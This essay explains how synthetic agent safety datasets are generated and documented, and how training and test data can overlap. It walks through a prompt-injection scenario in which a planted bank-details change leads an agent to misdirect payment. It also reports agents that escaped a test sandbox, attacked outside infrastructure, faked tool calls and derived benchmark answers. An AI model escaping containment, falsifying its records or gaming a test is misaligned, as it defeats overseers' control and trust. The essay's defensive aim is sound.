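# Provenance documentation for synthetic agent safety datasets

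## How synthetic agent safety data is made, and what it means for a test set to be independent

An AI agent is a language model that works in several steps: it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) emphasizes the tools, which let an agent run code, call outside services or message other agents. Tools also make mistakes more serious, because an agent can wrongly delete a folder or pay a stranger, which is worse than a chatbot writing a bad paragraph.

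Researchers who train or test agents for safety work with scenarios and trajectories. A scenario is a written situation that includes a task, the available tools and, optionally, a source of risk. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the user's request, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the replies. *AgentDoG* (2026), which trains models to judge trajectories, represents each step as a pair (aᵢ, oᵢ), an action and the observation that follows it. It counts a run as unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the final reply is harmless.

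Language models now write much of the data in synthetic agent safety datasets. A dataset's provenance is where its records came from and every step taken to make, alter and select them. Readers need this information because the same process can produce both the training examples and the test, in which case a high score may measure familiarity with that process.

### Why researchers generate failures

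There is no large public collection of real agent disasters. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It believed that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were evaluations. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and privacy constraints kept staff from reading the underlying data to check the classifications. The same constraints would make it hard to publish the data.

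Staging the failures on real machines is no easier. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer, points out that wiping a disk or clicking a phishing link changes the system permanently. Someone must then restore the machine from a snapshot each time, which makes it impractical to collect more than 10,000 examples. *MirrorGuard* simulates a computer in text instead. Labeling real runs by hand is also expensive, and *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), which studies duties that agents leave undone, gives this expense as a reason to generate runs instead.

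### One scenario, from risk category to finished record

The easiest way to see how synthetic agent safety data is made is to follow one invented scenario through a generation pipeline. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its pipeline, StepGen, in enough detail to do this.

The pipeline starts from a seed taxonomy, a list of risk categories. StepGen draws three entries at once: where the risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. A compatibility table rules out combinations that make no sense. An allowed draw might combine indirect prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the agent reads), failure to check a tool's output, and financial loss.

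StepGen then samples 8 to 15 tools from a pool of about 9,200. Zheng and colleagues collected most of the pool from public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. The invented scenario gets a mail reader, a document reader, a supplier directory, a payment tool and a few tools it will not need.

A planner model now writes the story, in which an office manager asks the agent to pay this month's outstanding invoices. One invoice will contain a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent will pay the new account. A second call to the planner turns this draft into a structured plan that marks exactly one step, the payment, as unsafe. If a plan has no unsafe step, or several, StepGen requests another, and it drops the episode after three failures.

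The invoice and the bank are fictional. A language model writes the agent's thoughts and tool calls, and a language model also imitates most of the tools, though calculators and search follow fixed rules. At the planned step, the simulator inserts the line about the new account, using a template for that type of risk. The model playing the agent sees the full plan when it writes each action, so it makes the bad payment because the plan calls for it. The trajectory therefore records a model's idea of how an agent fails, which may differ from how agents actually fail.

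StepGen then goes back to the point just before the payment and writes two safe endings. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it explains the problem and continues safely. StepGen also writes a harmless story that uses the same tools, so that a model trained on the data does not learn to associate payment tools with danger.

Every action then gets a label, safe or unsafe, with a written explanation. The first filter is a set of fixed rules that checks the format, the tool names and the position of the injected line. The second is a model that scores each group of trajectories on six scales from 0 to 3, including one for whether the tool outputs are plausible. To pass, a group needs at least 14 of 18 points and no zeros. Zheng and colleagues give figures for one batch of 5,250 groups, of which 5,048 passed the rules and 1,630, or 31% of the original batch, also passed the model's scoring.

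The labels were in effect decided before the trajectories were written. *AgentDoG* also fixes the outcome before any model writes the story, and in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol writes 10,000 templates, each listing the duties that must remain undone when the run ends. Working in this order makes labels easy to produce. But each trajectory is written to fit its label, so a model trained on many of them may learn the habits of the model that wrote them along with what the labels are meant to teach.

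StepGen uses one language model, GLM-5.1, for nearly all of this work: planning, playing the agent, imitating the tools, labeling the steps and scoring the result. The invoice scenario is kept if GLM-5.1 rates its own output as plausible. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data may inherit the gaps, biases and errors of the teacher model and the taxonomy.

Other pipelines divide the work differently. *RePolicy* (2026) has one model write the entire trajectory from a sampled environment and tool set, then removes near-duplicates. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the planner and extends the range of tools. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models as generators.

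The finished records can be used to train a model or to test what it has learned. As training data, they teach either an agent, which learns to stop at the altered invoice, or a guard model, a separate model that judges whether an agent's trajectory is safe. Zheng and colleagues trained their guard on 7,000 examples from a pool of 10,815 StepGen records. A test for guard models consists of finished trajectories. *ATBench* (2026), for example, uses the output of a planner-based pipeline. A test for agents supplies only the situation, and the agent produces its own run. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) expanded 65 scenarios into 570 such cases, each with an instruction, mock tools and criteria for passing, and had human experts review them.

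### The ladder of independence

Problems arise when training and test data share an origin, and the general principle predates agents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields in which leakage affected 329 papers. They count dependence between training and test samples as leakage, unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. One of their examples is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images. The training and test images were different but came from the same patients, so the study had not tested its predictions on new patients. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, accordingly covers dependencies and duplicates separately from whether the researchers kept training and test data apart.

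In synthetic agent data, the generating machinery is the equivalent of the patient. The training pool is all the data from which a model's safety training examples came. Test-set independence is the degree to which a test set shares no items, sources or machinery with that pool, and these degrees can be ranked from least to most independent.

To see how it works, give the invoice scenario a sibling. A school secretary asks an agent to refund parents for a cancelled trip. One parent's email contains a line asking for the money to go to a different account, and the agent sends it there. The two records have no sentence in common, nor a name or a sum of money. Suppose the invoice record is in the training pool and the refund record is in the test set. From the bottom of the ladder up:

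| Rung | What the two sets must not share | Invoice record and refund record |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The same record or a near copy | Nothing shared |
| Sources | Seed examples, converted datasets, templates | Same template for the injected line |
| Tools | The same tools, or the same tools renamed | Same mail reader and payment tool |
| Risks | Branches of the seed taxonomy | Same three entries drawn |
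| Generator | The language model that wrote the records | Same model |
| Pipeline | Any of the prompts, sampling rules and filters | Same pipeline throughout |

The pair has the lowest level of independence. A search for copied text would find nothing, but a guard model could pass the refund case because it had learned that, in data from this pipeline, a change of bank details in a tool output always precedes an unsafe payment.

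Real datasets don't meet the levels of independence in order. A test set can come from a different generator model than the training set and still reuse the training tools, so readers need to know whether it meets each level. Zheng and colleagues checked this more thoroughly than most would, and their checks show how much the results for one model can differ between levels.

To check for overlap between items, Zheng and colleagues turned the user instructions into numerical vectors and found each test instruction's nearest neighbour in the training data. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of test instructions had a similarity below 0.90, which is decent evidence against near copies. Tool descriptions overlapped more, and on *ATBench* about a fifth of the test examples reached 0.90 or higher. They therefore removed the 186 of 3,000 training trajectories whose tools were that similar to a benchmark's,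 and trained again. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. Familiar tools do not seem to explain the scores, though there was only one training run per condition.

For the risks rung, they trained a version of the guard on two sources of risk and tested it on the other six in *ATBench*. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for the model before training and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. That is a good result for new risk sources, but StepGen samples its tools and risks following *ATBench*, so the training data and the test still share a design. Among the three benchmarks of whole trajectories, the final guard beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's much stronger general model, only on *ATBench*. I would not rely on this pattern, because the guard also beat GPT-5.4 on both single-step benchmarks, but the shared design could still explain it, and testing on held-out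 risks cannot rule that out.

The most independent kind of test set uses data from somebody else's workflow. After training, the team took 100 runs from Nemotron-AIQ, an agent safety dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, and labelled them by hand. The guard classified 82 correctly, while two rival guards managed 57 and 56. With 100 runs, the guard's score has a margin of error of seven or eight points either way, which is small compared with its lead. Of all the checks, this one gives the best evidence of whether the guard learned to judge safety in general or only learned patterns specific to StepGen.

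Shared sources are easy to miss because conversion changes how a record looks. *PASTABench* (2026) converted material from three existing datasets, on cooking plans, laboratory safety and tool use, into 1,139 new trajectories. A model trained on any of the three has already seen that dataset's hazards, even though every trajectory is new to it. Test and training data can also share a generator. *SingGuard-NSFA* used 74 models, so no single model's patterns dominate the data, but a test set generated by a popular open model has a fair chance of sharing that generator with the training pool. *SingGuard-NSFA* lists its generators, so a reader can check for this overlap.

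Two published works come close to the example of the invoice and the refund. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on 75,180 examples from simulated trajectories and tested it on four benchmarks, including the one by Chen and colleagues. In both pipelines, a coordinating model assigns work to three other models, which write the instruction, the tools and the grading criteria respectively. Both prompt templates begin with a red-team exercise on an agent's planning, then set requirements for the instruction, tools and criteria. For failures that begin with the agent, Xiong and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues and list the same four: missed dependencies, overly literal obedience, false assumptions and inefficient plans. They report no check for overlap.

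Their guard's largest gain came on that benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases, compared with 32.3% for Qwen3-8B, the general model they built the guard from. Xiong and colleagues credit the guard's training in forecasting what the agent will do next, but their ablation suggests that this explains only part of the gain. When they left the forecasting task out of training, the attack success rate on Chen and colleagues' benchmark was 21.1%, still well below Qwen3-8B's. On the two other benchmarks in the ablation, the guard without forecasting did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B (9.2% against 6.6%, and 14.3% against 12.3%). The rest of the training therefore helped only on the benchmark that resembles the training data.

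Shared tools for generating the training and test data would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had really learned about planning risks. That benchmark also left the most room for improvement. The published numbers cannot distinguish between these explanations. Each figure comes from a single training run, and nothing suggests that any test case entered the training data.

How independent a test set must be depends on what its users want to claim. A firm that knows its agents will meet altered invoices may want to claim only that its guard catches new ones. That claim is about data with the same structure as the training data, so the exception that Kapoor and Narayanan allow applies, and new items from new sources may be enough even if the risk categories are the same. To support a claim that the guard works on new risks, the test must cover branches of the taxonomy that are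 absent from the training pool. It should preferably use a taxonomy that someone else wrote, since one author's categories tend to resemble one another. A claim about agents in real use needs test data from a different pipeline, or data that no pipeline generated.

Kapoor and Narayanan warn that dependence is hard to handle in general, because researchers often do not know how their samples depend on one another. Makers of synthetic data are better placed because they chose the taxonomy, templates, tools and generator model, and can record these choices in a datasheet or similar document.

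## Datasheets, data cards and data statements, adapted to generated scenarios

The datasheet, the data statement and the data card are three well-known forms for documenting a dataset. They were designed between 2018 and 2022, mostly for data that people had written, photographed or labeled. Many of their questions still work when a language model writes the records. Others need rewording, and a few can now be answered truthfully without showing whether a test set is independent.

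### What each form is for

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They worried about developers training or testing a model on data that does not match the setting where they will use it. They cite a study in which three commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% on darker-skinned women. A datasheet has seven sections that follow a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labeling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also want people to write the answers manually, hoping that creators will reconsider their choices as they write.

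*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) focuses more narrowly on whose language a dataset contains. Speech recognizers, for example, work better for people who resemble the speakers in the training data. The form covers the reasons for choosing the texts (the curation rationale), the language variety, the demographics of speakers and annotators, the speech situation, the genre and topic, and the recording quality. If a dataset is built from older datasets, its data statement also includes the older datasets' statements in an appendix. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, expand the form to 17 elements, with separate ones for preprocessing, limitations and maintenance.

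*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a documentation format designed for a mixed readership at Google, including reviewers who have to judge a dataset they may never use. A data card is a grid of short answers that become more detailed from left to right. Its 31 themes include funding, upstream sources, filtering, labeling, past uses and known correlations. The team produced 22 cards with 12 groups inside the company. One card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels in an image dataset were "unknown", which led reviewers to ask what the criteria for that label were.

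None of these forms was designed to prove independence. Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or verifying a dataset's contents. But they expected each domain to adapt the questions to its own data, and there are many reasons to do so for synthetic agent data.

### Which questions still work

Most questions about a dataset's contents also apply to synthetic datasets, which still have a purpose, a size, labels and errors. Gebru and colleagues ask about redundancies, which matter more when one template can produce thousands of similar emails. They also ask whether anyone keeps a list of the papers and systems that use the dataset. For a training set, evaluators can use this list to identify models that have already been trained on the data.

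Most datasheet questions about people do not apply to generated scenarios. Creators whose data does not relate to people may skip ahead at two points in a datasheet, omitting eight questions in total on matters such as consent and sensitive personal information. The office manager in the invoice scenario is fictional, so Zheng and colleagues could skip all eight for StepGen and a reader would lose little.

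Questions that allow a truthful but uninformative answer do more harm. Gebru and colleagues ask what mechanism collected the data, and their examples include a software program and a software API. "A software API" is a correct answer for nearly any pipeline that calls a hosted model, but it doesn't identify the model. In the template from Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, authors can tick "Synthetically generated data" as the subject and "Artificially Generated" as the collection method. The provenance section has general boxes for source, platform, dates and selection criteria, but none specifically for the generator model or its prompts. Authors could describe the model and prompts in the general boxes, but they could also tick the two options and leave those details out.

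McMillan-Major and Bender define synthetic text as text produced by an algorithm. For a wholly synthetic dataset, they ask authors to describe, if possible, the demographics of the people whose language went into the generator's training data. This fits their interest in whose language a dataset represents, but it helps little in judging independence. Few authors could provide this information for a large commercial model, and it would be nearly the same for two unrelated models trained on similar web text.

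The generator model is a better substitute for the speaker, whom Bender and Friedman define as the individual who produced a piece of language. For the invoice scenario, the speaker entry would be GLM-5.1. If the prompts assigned the model a persona, the data statement should report it as an instruction and not as a demographic fact, because a model prompted to write as a retired nurse from Ohio only imitates how such a person writes.

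The speech situation also changes. Bender and Friedman ask whether the speakers followed a script and whom they were addressing. A StepGen trajectory reads like an agent's spontaneous work, but the model was following a plan, so a reader needs to know what the model could see when it wrote the trajectory.

Pushkarna and colleagues break each theme into three levels of detail, which is a useful way to add questions about generation. The first level would cover whether a model wrote any of the data, which is all that a tick-box for synthetic data records. The second would cover which model, with which prompts, and for what share of the records. The third would cover why the authors chose that generator and how the choice might affect the dataset's use as a test. In their experience, the broadest questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful, while questions about reasons were the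 hardest because teams had to explain things they had never written down.

The table below lists rewritten versions of the questions most relevant to independence. Sampling settings, in the first row, are values such as temperature that control how random a model's word choices are.

| Form | Question for data made by people | Question for generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Who collected the data, and how did you pay them? | Which model version wrote each part, on what dates and at what sampling settings? Who wrote the prompts and checked the output? |
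| Datasheet | What procedures did you use to collect the data? | What were the prompts? What triggered a retry, and how many records did each filter reject? |
| Datasheet | Is the dataset a sample from a larger set? | Which taxonomy, templates and tools did the pipeline draw from, and with what probabilities? |
| Datasheet | Does the dataset rely on outside resources? | Which hosted models and tool servers would someone need to regenerate it, and do those versions still exist? |
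| Datasheet | Did you save the raw data? | Did you keep the drafts and the rejected records? |
| Datasheet | Do you recommend particular training and test splits? | Which sources, templates, tools, risk categories and models do the splits share? |
| Data card | What are the upstream sources? | Which datasets supplied seed examples, tools or converted records, and where did those datasets come from? |
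| Data card | Which datasets should users not combine with this one? | On which test sets would a model trained on this data have an unfair advantage? |
| Data card | Did people or machines label the data? | Did the pipeline fix the label before writing the record? Did the same model write and check it? |
| Data statement | Why did you choose these texts? | Why these risk categories, and whose taxonomy did you start from? |
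| Data statement | Who are the speakers? | Which model wrote each voice, and what personas did the prompts assign? |
| Data statement | What was the speech situation? | What could the model see when it wrote, including any plan or label? |

The question about rejected records is easy to overlook because a conventional datasheet describes the records that remain. For StepGen, filtering by the model's plausibility scores removed about two-thirds of one batch. A datasheet that gave only the final count would not show how strongly that one model's scores had shaped the data.

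Documentation for an agent safety dataset should list the whole chain of upstream sources, which is more than current guidance requires. McMillan-Major and Bender tell authors to link only the immediate source, so if B came from A and C came from B, the statement for C refers only to B. For most purposes this avoids clutter. But a new dataset built on *PASTABench* would inherit the hazards of the three datasets behind it, while its data statement would name only *PASTABench*. Readers could trace the other three only if every dataset in the chain had its own documentation.

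Google's data card template has a field for warning users about data they should not combine with the dataset. A team that builds a training set can use the same field to name the test sets that came from its pipeline. The team is well placed to do this because it has often built both.

Authors also need a reliable way to fill in the answers. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy a finished card for a similar dataset and end up with "identical but inaccurate responses". A pipeline that produces one release after another, with a new generator model each time, clearly runs the same risk. Recording the facts automatically would help. Pushkarna and colleagues favor automation for technical details, while Gebru and colleagues oppose it because they want creators to reflect. The two positions are compatible here because software can log the model version, dates, settings and rejections more accurately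 than people can remember them, and people can still explain why they chose the taxonomy and the filters.

Gebru and colleagues found that product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final datasheet spreads them across the stages of making a dataset. Questions about generation probably belong in the existing sections too, since authors could leave a separate "synthetic data" section blank. The collection and processing sections, where these questions would go, need attention because *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that authors fill them in least, and fill in uses and motivation most fully.

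### Croissant and the 2026 submission rules

Unlike datasheets, data cards and data statements, which are for people to read, Croissant is a format for dataset descriptions that software can read. The author writes the description in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The *Croissant Format Specification* defines the vocabulary and is published by MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared standards and benchmarks for machine learning. Adding a description leaves the data files unchanged, according to the original paper, *Croissant* (2024). The format is commonly used to load datasets into tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow without custom code.

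Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, added machine-readable provenance based on an existing vocabulary called PROV-O. Authors can state what a dataset or part of it derives from, which activity generated it, and which person, organization or software is responsible for it. A file for StepGen could name the public tool servers as a source, the generation run as the activity and GLM-5.1 as the software. If a test set's file used the same identifiers, rather than just "a large language model", a program could find the shared generator without anyone reading either paper. Authors still decide how much of their pipeline to record.

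NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, already required a Croissant file for datasets in its evaluations and datasets track. For 2026, it extended the requirement to Responsible AI metadata, which covers how a dataset was made, its limitations and its intended use (NeurIPS, 2026). In an earlier round, NeurIPS found that most accepted papers had the Croissant file but hardly any used the Responsible AI extension.

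Parts of the new metadata suit synthetic data well. For the bias field, NeurIPS advises particular care with synthetic datasets and draws attention to their generators. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* also has a limitations section, where authors describe the tasks a dataset was not designed for and when they expect it to fail. An author could use this section to warn against using the dataset to test models trained on data from the same pipeline.

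The automatic checks are much weaker than the guidance. The NeurIPS validator checks that the file is valid JSON and follows the Croissant schema, that the required Responsible AI fields are present, and that records load in a reasonable time. It does not assess the quality of the answers, so a vague sentence about synthetic data can pass just as a full account of the pipeline can, and reviewers would have to notice the difference.

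Agent tests may also fall outside the requirement. The track accepts data generators and reinforcement learning environments, according to the NeurIPS call for papers. But under the conference's hosting guidelines, authors need not host a dataset if their contribution is an executable environment or codebase. Many agent tests take that form, with code that sets up a mailbox and some tools, plants an instruction and lets the agent act. The rules for hosted datasets do not clearly apply to these tests, even if a language model wrote every scenario in them.

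Authors can use a datasheet together with a newer format such as Croissant metadata. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) released a synthetic dataset of agent runs with both.

### Five types of contamination

A very well documented dataset can still give a misleading score, because the score also depends on what the tested model has seen. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore introduces a form for describing a score. It counts a score as contaminated if information about the answers reached the system by some route other than the ability under test.

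That information can arrive during training or during the test. Information that arrives in training can concern the test item, the item's source material, the event that later settled the answer, or the pattern that the items follow. Together with information that arrives during the test, this makes five types. Angulo and colleagues order them so that each type survives the usual remedy for the one before it. The examples in the table apply their types to agent safety.

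| Type | What reaches the system | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | | Keep the test private and remove its items from training data | The training pool contains the refund record itself |
| Derivative | The item's source material | Keeping the test private | Track sources, or write items that draw on several | The pool contains the fraud report on which someone based the refund record |
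| Temporal | The outcome of an event | Tracking sources | Use events still unresolved at the training cutoff | An agent must judge a real supplier, and the pool contains its later conviction |
| Distributional | The pattern behind the items | Writing new items after the cutoff | Vary the items, or generate new ones from a published procedure | The pool contains the invoice record, and the test contains the refund record |
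| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Every remedy for training data | Isolate the test environment and review transcripts | The agent finds the grading criteria in a file |

Keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. This matters for synthetic data because a team can easily generate 10,000 records and keep 1,000 private as a held-out test. Nobody could have trained on those 1,000, but a model trained on the other 9,000 would have learned the pattern both sets share.

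Some of the contamination types fit generated scenarios better than others. Temporal contamination rarely arises when the supplier and the bank are fictional, because no later event can settle the case. Distributional contamination covers most of the ladder of independence. Shared tools, risk categories, generator models and pipelines would all go under this one entry, so authors need to add a note saying which they mean.

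Remedies for distributional contamination can also fail. Angulo and colleagues let a reporter mark it as controlled only after altering the items without changing the ability under test, for example by replacing names and numbers, and reporting how much the score changes. If a guard model has learned to flag every change of bank details, renaming the school and changing the sum will not affect its score, so the contamination could be marked as controlled even though the shared pattern remains. Generating new items does not help either if the training pool came from the same generator.

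A near miss would be more revealing, and Angulo and colleagues recommend such cases for preventing this kind of contamination. For example, a supplier may really have changed banks, and the agent may have confirmed the new details by phone before paying. A guard that relies on the pattern will flag this payment too. The test then measures whether the guard can tell a justified payment from an unjustified one.

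### The four-field form

The five types make up one field of the form. The other three give a reader the context for a score:

- **Strata:** the score for each subgroup of the test, such as each risk category, with the number of cases and an interval.
- **Elicitation budget:** the software that ran the model, its version, the resources allowed, the number of attempts and how the reporter turned several attempts into one result.
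- **Contamination controls:** one entry for each of the five types, which can be controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.
- **Regeneration:** whether the procedure that generated the test is public, so that others can make new items.

Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an entry because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data, and requiring certainty would penalize honest reporters. They ask reporters to state with each such entry whether the information is unavailable to outsiders, was never checked, or is known but confidential. This solves a problem that Pushkarna and colleagues ran into. Their teams wrote "N/A" when unsure of an answer, but readers wanted to know whether missing information was secret or unknown.

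One of the worked examples covers an agent that searches clinical genetics literature. The reporter marks direct contamination as controlled, because nobody published the scored cases with their labels, and derivative contamination as not controlled, because the cases come from published reports. The reporter marks temporal contamination as unknown, because outsiders cannot verify when the models' training data ends. The reporter also claims control over acquired contamination, citing a disabled network and reviewed transcripts. The accompanying software flags that claim, because the record contains no evidence that the agent stayed inside its test environment.

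That last check addresses a real risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Angulo and colleagues draw on public accounts of the incident, including an independent investigation that estimated that over 7% of the transcripts it examined contained deliberately faked tool calls. If an agent can alter its transcript, the transcript is therefore poor evidence that the agent stayed within bounds.

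The incident also complicates the advice to publish generation procedures. Most of the agents had worked out how the benchmark creates the secret string that serves as each task's answer, and OpenAI said the benchmark's published code was enough to derive it. It is not known whether this affected any reported score. Still, a public generator can make leaked items matter less, but it can also let a capable agent compute the answers during the test. Publishing the prompts and the taxonomy carries less of this risk than publishing whatever determines the answer to a particular item.

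Acquired contamination usually applies to an agent under test, but not to a guard model that reads finished trajectories and has no tools. In either case, the entries are the reporter's own claims. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their form makes a missing claim easy to spot but cannot prevent a false one.

### Why independence needs two documents

Angulo and colleagues distinguish between documents released with a dataset and documents attached to a reported score. Datasheets, data cards and Croissant files are the first kind, and the four-field form is the second.

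Their main argument for the second kind of document is based on acquired contamination. Whether an agent found the answers depends on the model, the software around it and its network access during the run. A benchmark's creators cannot vouch for other people's later runs. They say the other four types of contamination concern the relation between a dataset and a training corpus, which someone can assess once, at release.

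For agent safety data, this understates the need for a score-side document. Each model has its own training pool, so there is no single training corpus to compare with, and many of the models that a benchmark will eventually test do not exist when it is released. For example, *ATBench*'s makers could document their taxonomy, tools and planner, but they could not have known that Zheng and colleagues would later follow *ATBench* when sampling StepGen's tools and risks. Only the team that trained the guard could report that connection.

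The score-side document is not enough by itself, either. Zheng and colleagues could measure the overlap between their tools and those in *ATBench* only because they had the benchmark's tool descriptions. If its makers had kept the tools secret, Zheng and colleagues would have had to report the overlap as "unknown".

The data statement came close to this arrangement in 2018. Bender and Friedman proposed a summary of 60 to 100 words for every paper that uses a dataset to train, tune or test a system. A paper on a guard model would then carry one summary for its training data and another for its test data, but nobody would have to compare the two. McMillan-Major and Bender advise against comparisons with other datasets in the summary, so that it stays usable for decades. That is reasonable advice for describing one dataset, but the comparison then has to go somewhere else.

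An overlap statement reports what the test set and the training pool share and how the authors measured the overlap. To make one possible, the dataset's documentation should describe the pipeline in enough detail for other teams to compare it with their own. The document that reports a score should describe the training pool in the same terms. If one team names its generator and the other mentions only "a strong open model", readers cannot tell whether both used the same model.

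The arrangement is simplest when the team that trained a model also reports its score. Often, though, a university lab tests a company's closed model on somebody else's benchmark without knowing the training pool or the pipelines that produced it. Angulo and colleagues suggest that developers need to supply the missing facts where "unknown" entries accumulate. They expect evaluators to check for distributional contamination by altering test items, but a guard that has learned the patterns in a pipeline's output can pass many altered versions. Usually only the developer knows whether the training pool and the test came from the same pipeline.

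## Six disclosures and what each lets a reader conclude

Comparing a test set with a training pool requires six facts about each: the generator model, the prompts, the seed taxonomy, the filtering steps, the tool environment, and any overlap already measured. Datasheets and similar formats have room for all six, but they also allow answers that sound complete and let a reader conclude nothing. The table pairs some answers of that kind with the minimum useful answer.

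| Disclosure | Looks adequate | Minimum useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Generator model | "Generated with a frontier LLM" | Exact version, dates and sampling settings for each job (planning, playing the agent, imitating tools, labeling), with each model's share of the records |
| Prompts | "Carefully designed few-shot prompts" | Full text, including system messages and worked examples, and the lists that fill any blanks |
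| Seed taxonomy | "Covers a comprehensive range of risks" | Categories with definitions, where they came from, the sampling rule, and the number of records per combination |
| Filtering steps | "Three independent judges approved every item" | Each filter in order, who or what applied it, how many records it rejected and why, and any model whose failures decided what stayed |
| Tool environment | "More than 2,000 realistic tools" | The collection behind each tool, any renaming, and whether software or a model produces the outputs |
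| Overlap | "We found no data leakage" | Which pool, which part of each record, the method, the threshold and the resulting proportion |

### The generator model

*RePolicy* describes the writer of its trajectories as an "API-based language model", which could mean almost any model. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to check an agent's tool calls one at a time. They name gpt-4o-2024-0806, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the agent in every run in the largest part of their test. This is more helpful, because a reader can check whether the same version generated a training pool and can see that GPT-4o is also one of the models they test.

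The version matters because a model tends to repeat certain outputs. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) traces repetition in large synthetic datasets to the generator's lack of memory between batches, which leads it to return to its most probable outputs each time. Two teams that use the same model are likely to get similar data for the same reason, unless their prompts steer it toward different outputs.

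Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the generator for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Taiwan, put the correct answer in option A 84% of the time, so they shuffled the options. Similar habits are harder to notice in agent trajectories, which have no lettered options to count. If a generator tends to place the malicious line in the third tool output, nobody will find out until someone thinks to count where those lines appear.

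A shared generator gives a reader reason to look for shared patterns, though only experiments can show how much those patterns raise a score. Different model names are weak evidence of independence, since developers often fine-tune several models from one base or train one model on another's output.

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) provides a nearly complete entry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 1,342 items in its test of agent decisions, along with the answer key, and was one of the two judges that reviewed the items. A reader who knows this can look for a family advantage in the results of the two other Claude models among the eight tested. They took the top two places at choosing an agent's next move, but at diagnosing failed runs one came first and the other sixth. These results neither confirm nor rule out a family advantage. Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn against ranking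 models on labels from a single model family.

### Prompts and their worked examples

With the full text of the prompts, a reader can see what the authors asked the generator to produce and compare it with another pipeline's prompts. The templates of Xiong and colleagues closely resemble those of Chen and colleagues. This resemblance came to light because both teams had published their templates. Prompts do not show whether the generator followed them, and the same prompts can produce quite different data with another model.

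The worked example, a sample record that shows the generator what to produce, is usually the part of a prompt that has the most visible effect on the data. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that examples help because the model can mimic them, but that the model may also repeat their patterns as a result. If the prompt behind the invoice scenario contains an example in which a supplier announces new bank details just before a long weekend, many of the generated records may also include long weekends. If a second team uses the same example to generate its own test set, that set will include long weekends too, even though it contains none of the first team's records and the second team may never have seen them.

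Models differ in how much they copy from their prompts. Huang and colleagues saw this while testing models, not while generating data. Their instructions included an example of the answer format, with a placeholder character in place of the answer letter. One model with 675 billion parameters copied the placeholder and came last, with 58.2%. With a different placeholder, it came first, with 83.9%. Another model lost only 17 of 60,389 questions because of the first placeholder. A reader therefore needs both the prompts and the generator's name to judge how much copying to expect.

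"Few-shot prompts with curated examples" identifies the technique but not the examples. Authors can easily disclose more by searching the finished data for distinctive phrases from each example and reporting the number of hits. They can publish that number even if they have reasons to withhold the prompts.

### The seed taxonomy

The two taxonomies together show which of a test's risks the training pool left out, but the answer depends on whether the reader compares single categories or combinations of them. *ATBench* sorts unsafe trajectories by 8 sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of harm, which makes 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations. It has 497 unsafe trajectories, so at most 44% of the combinations can appear. Two datasets of that size could share every category but very few combinations. Authors should report the proportion of categories shared and the proportion of combinations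 shared, because the first bears on claims about new risks and the second on how closely individual records may resemble each other.

The category drawn from a taxonomy is an instruction to the generator, which may write a trajectory that doesn't fit it. Human reviewers read all of *ATBench* and corrected 165 detailed labels on 129 unsafe trajectories, about a quarter of the total. An author who computes shared categories from the instructions alone will misclassify some records.

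Sampling weights belong in the entry too. Mazaheri and Mazaheri included extra cases in which the agent should ask for confirmation or recover from a mistake, because they consider irreversible actions the hardest to evaluate. The average score on such a test therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would make errors in ordinary office work.

Two taxonomies may cover the same risks under different names. For example, one team may use "indirect prompt injection" for what another calls "untrusted external content". The proportion of categories they share therefore means little without a published table that maps one list to the other. Deciding which categories match takes judgment, so readers should be able to see the matches.

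### Filters, labelers and contestants

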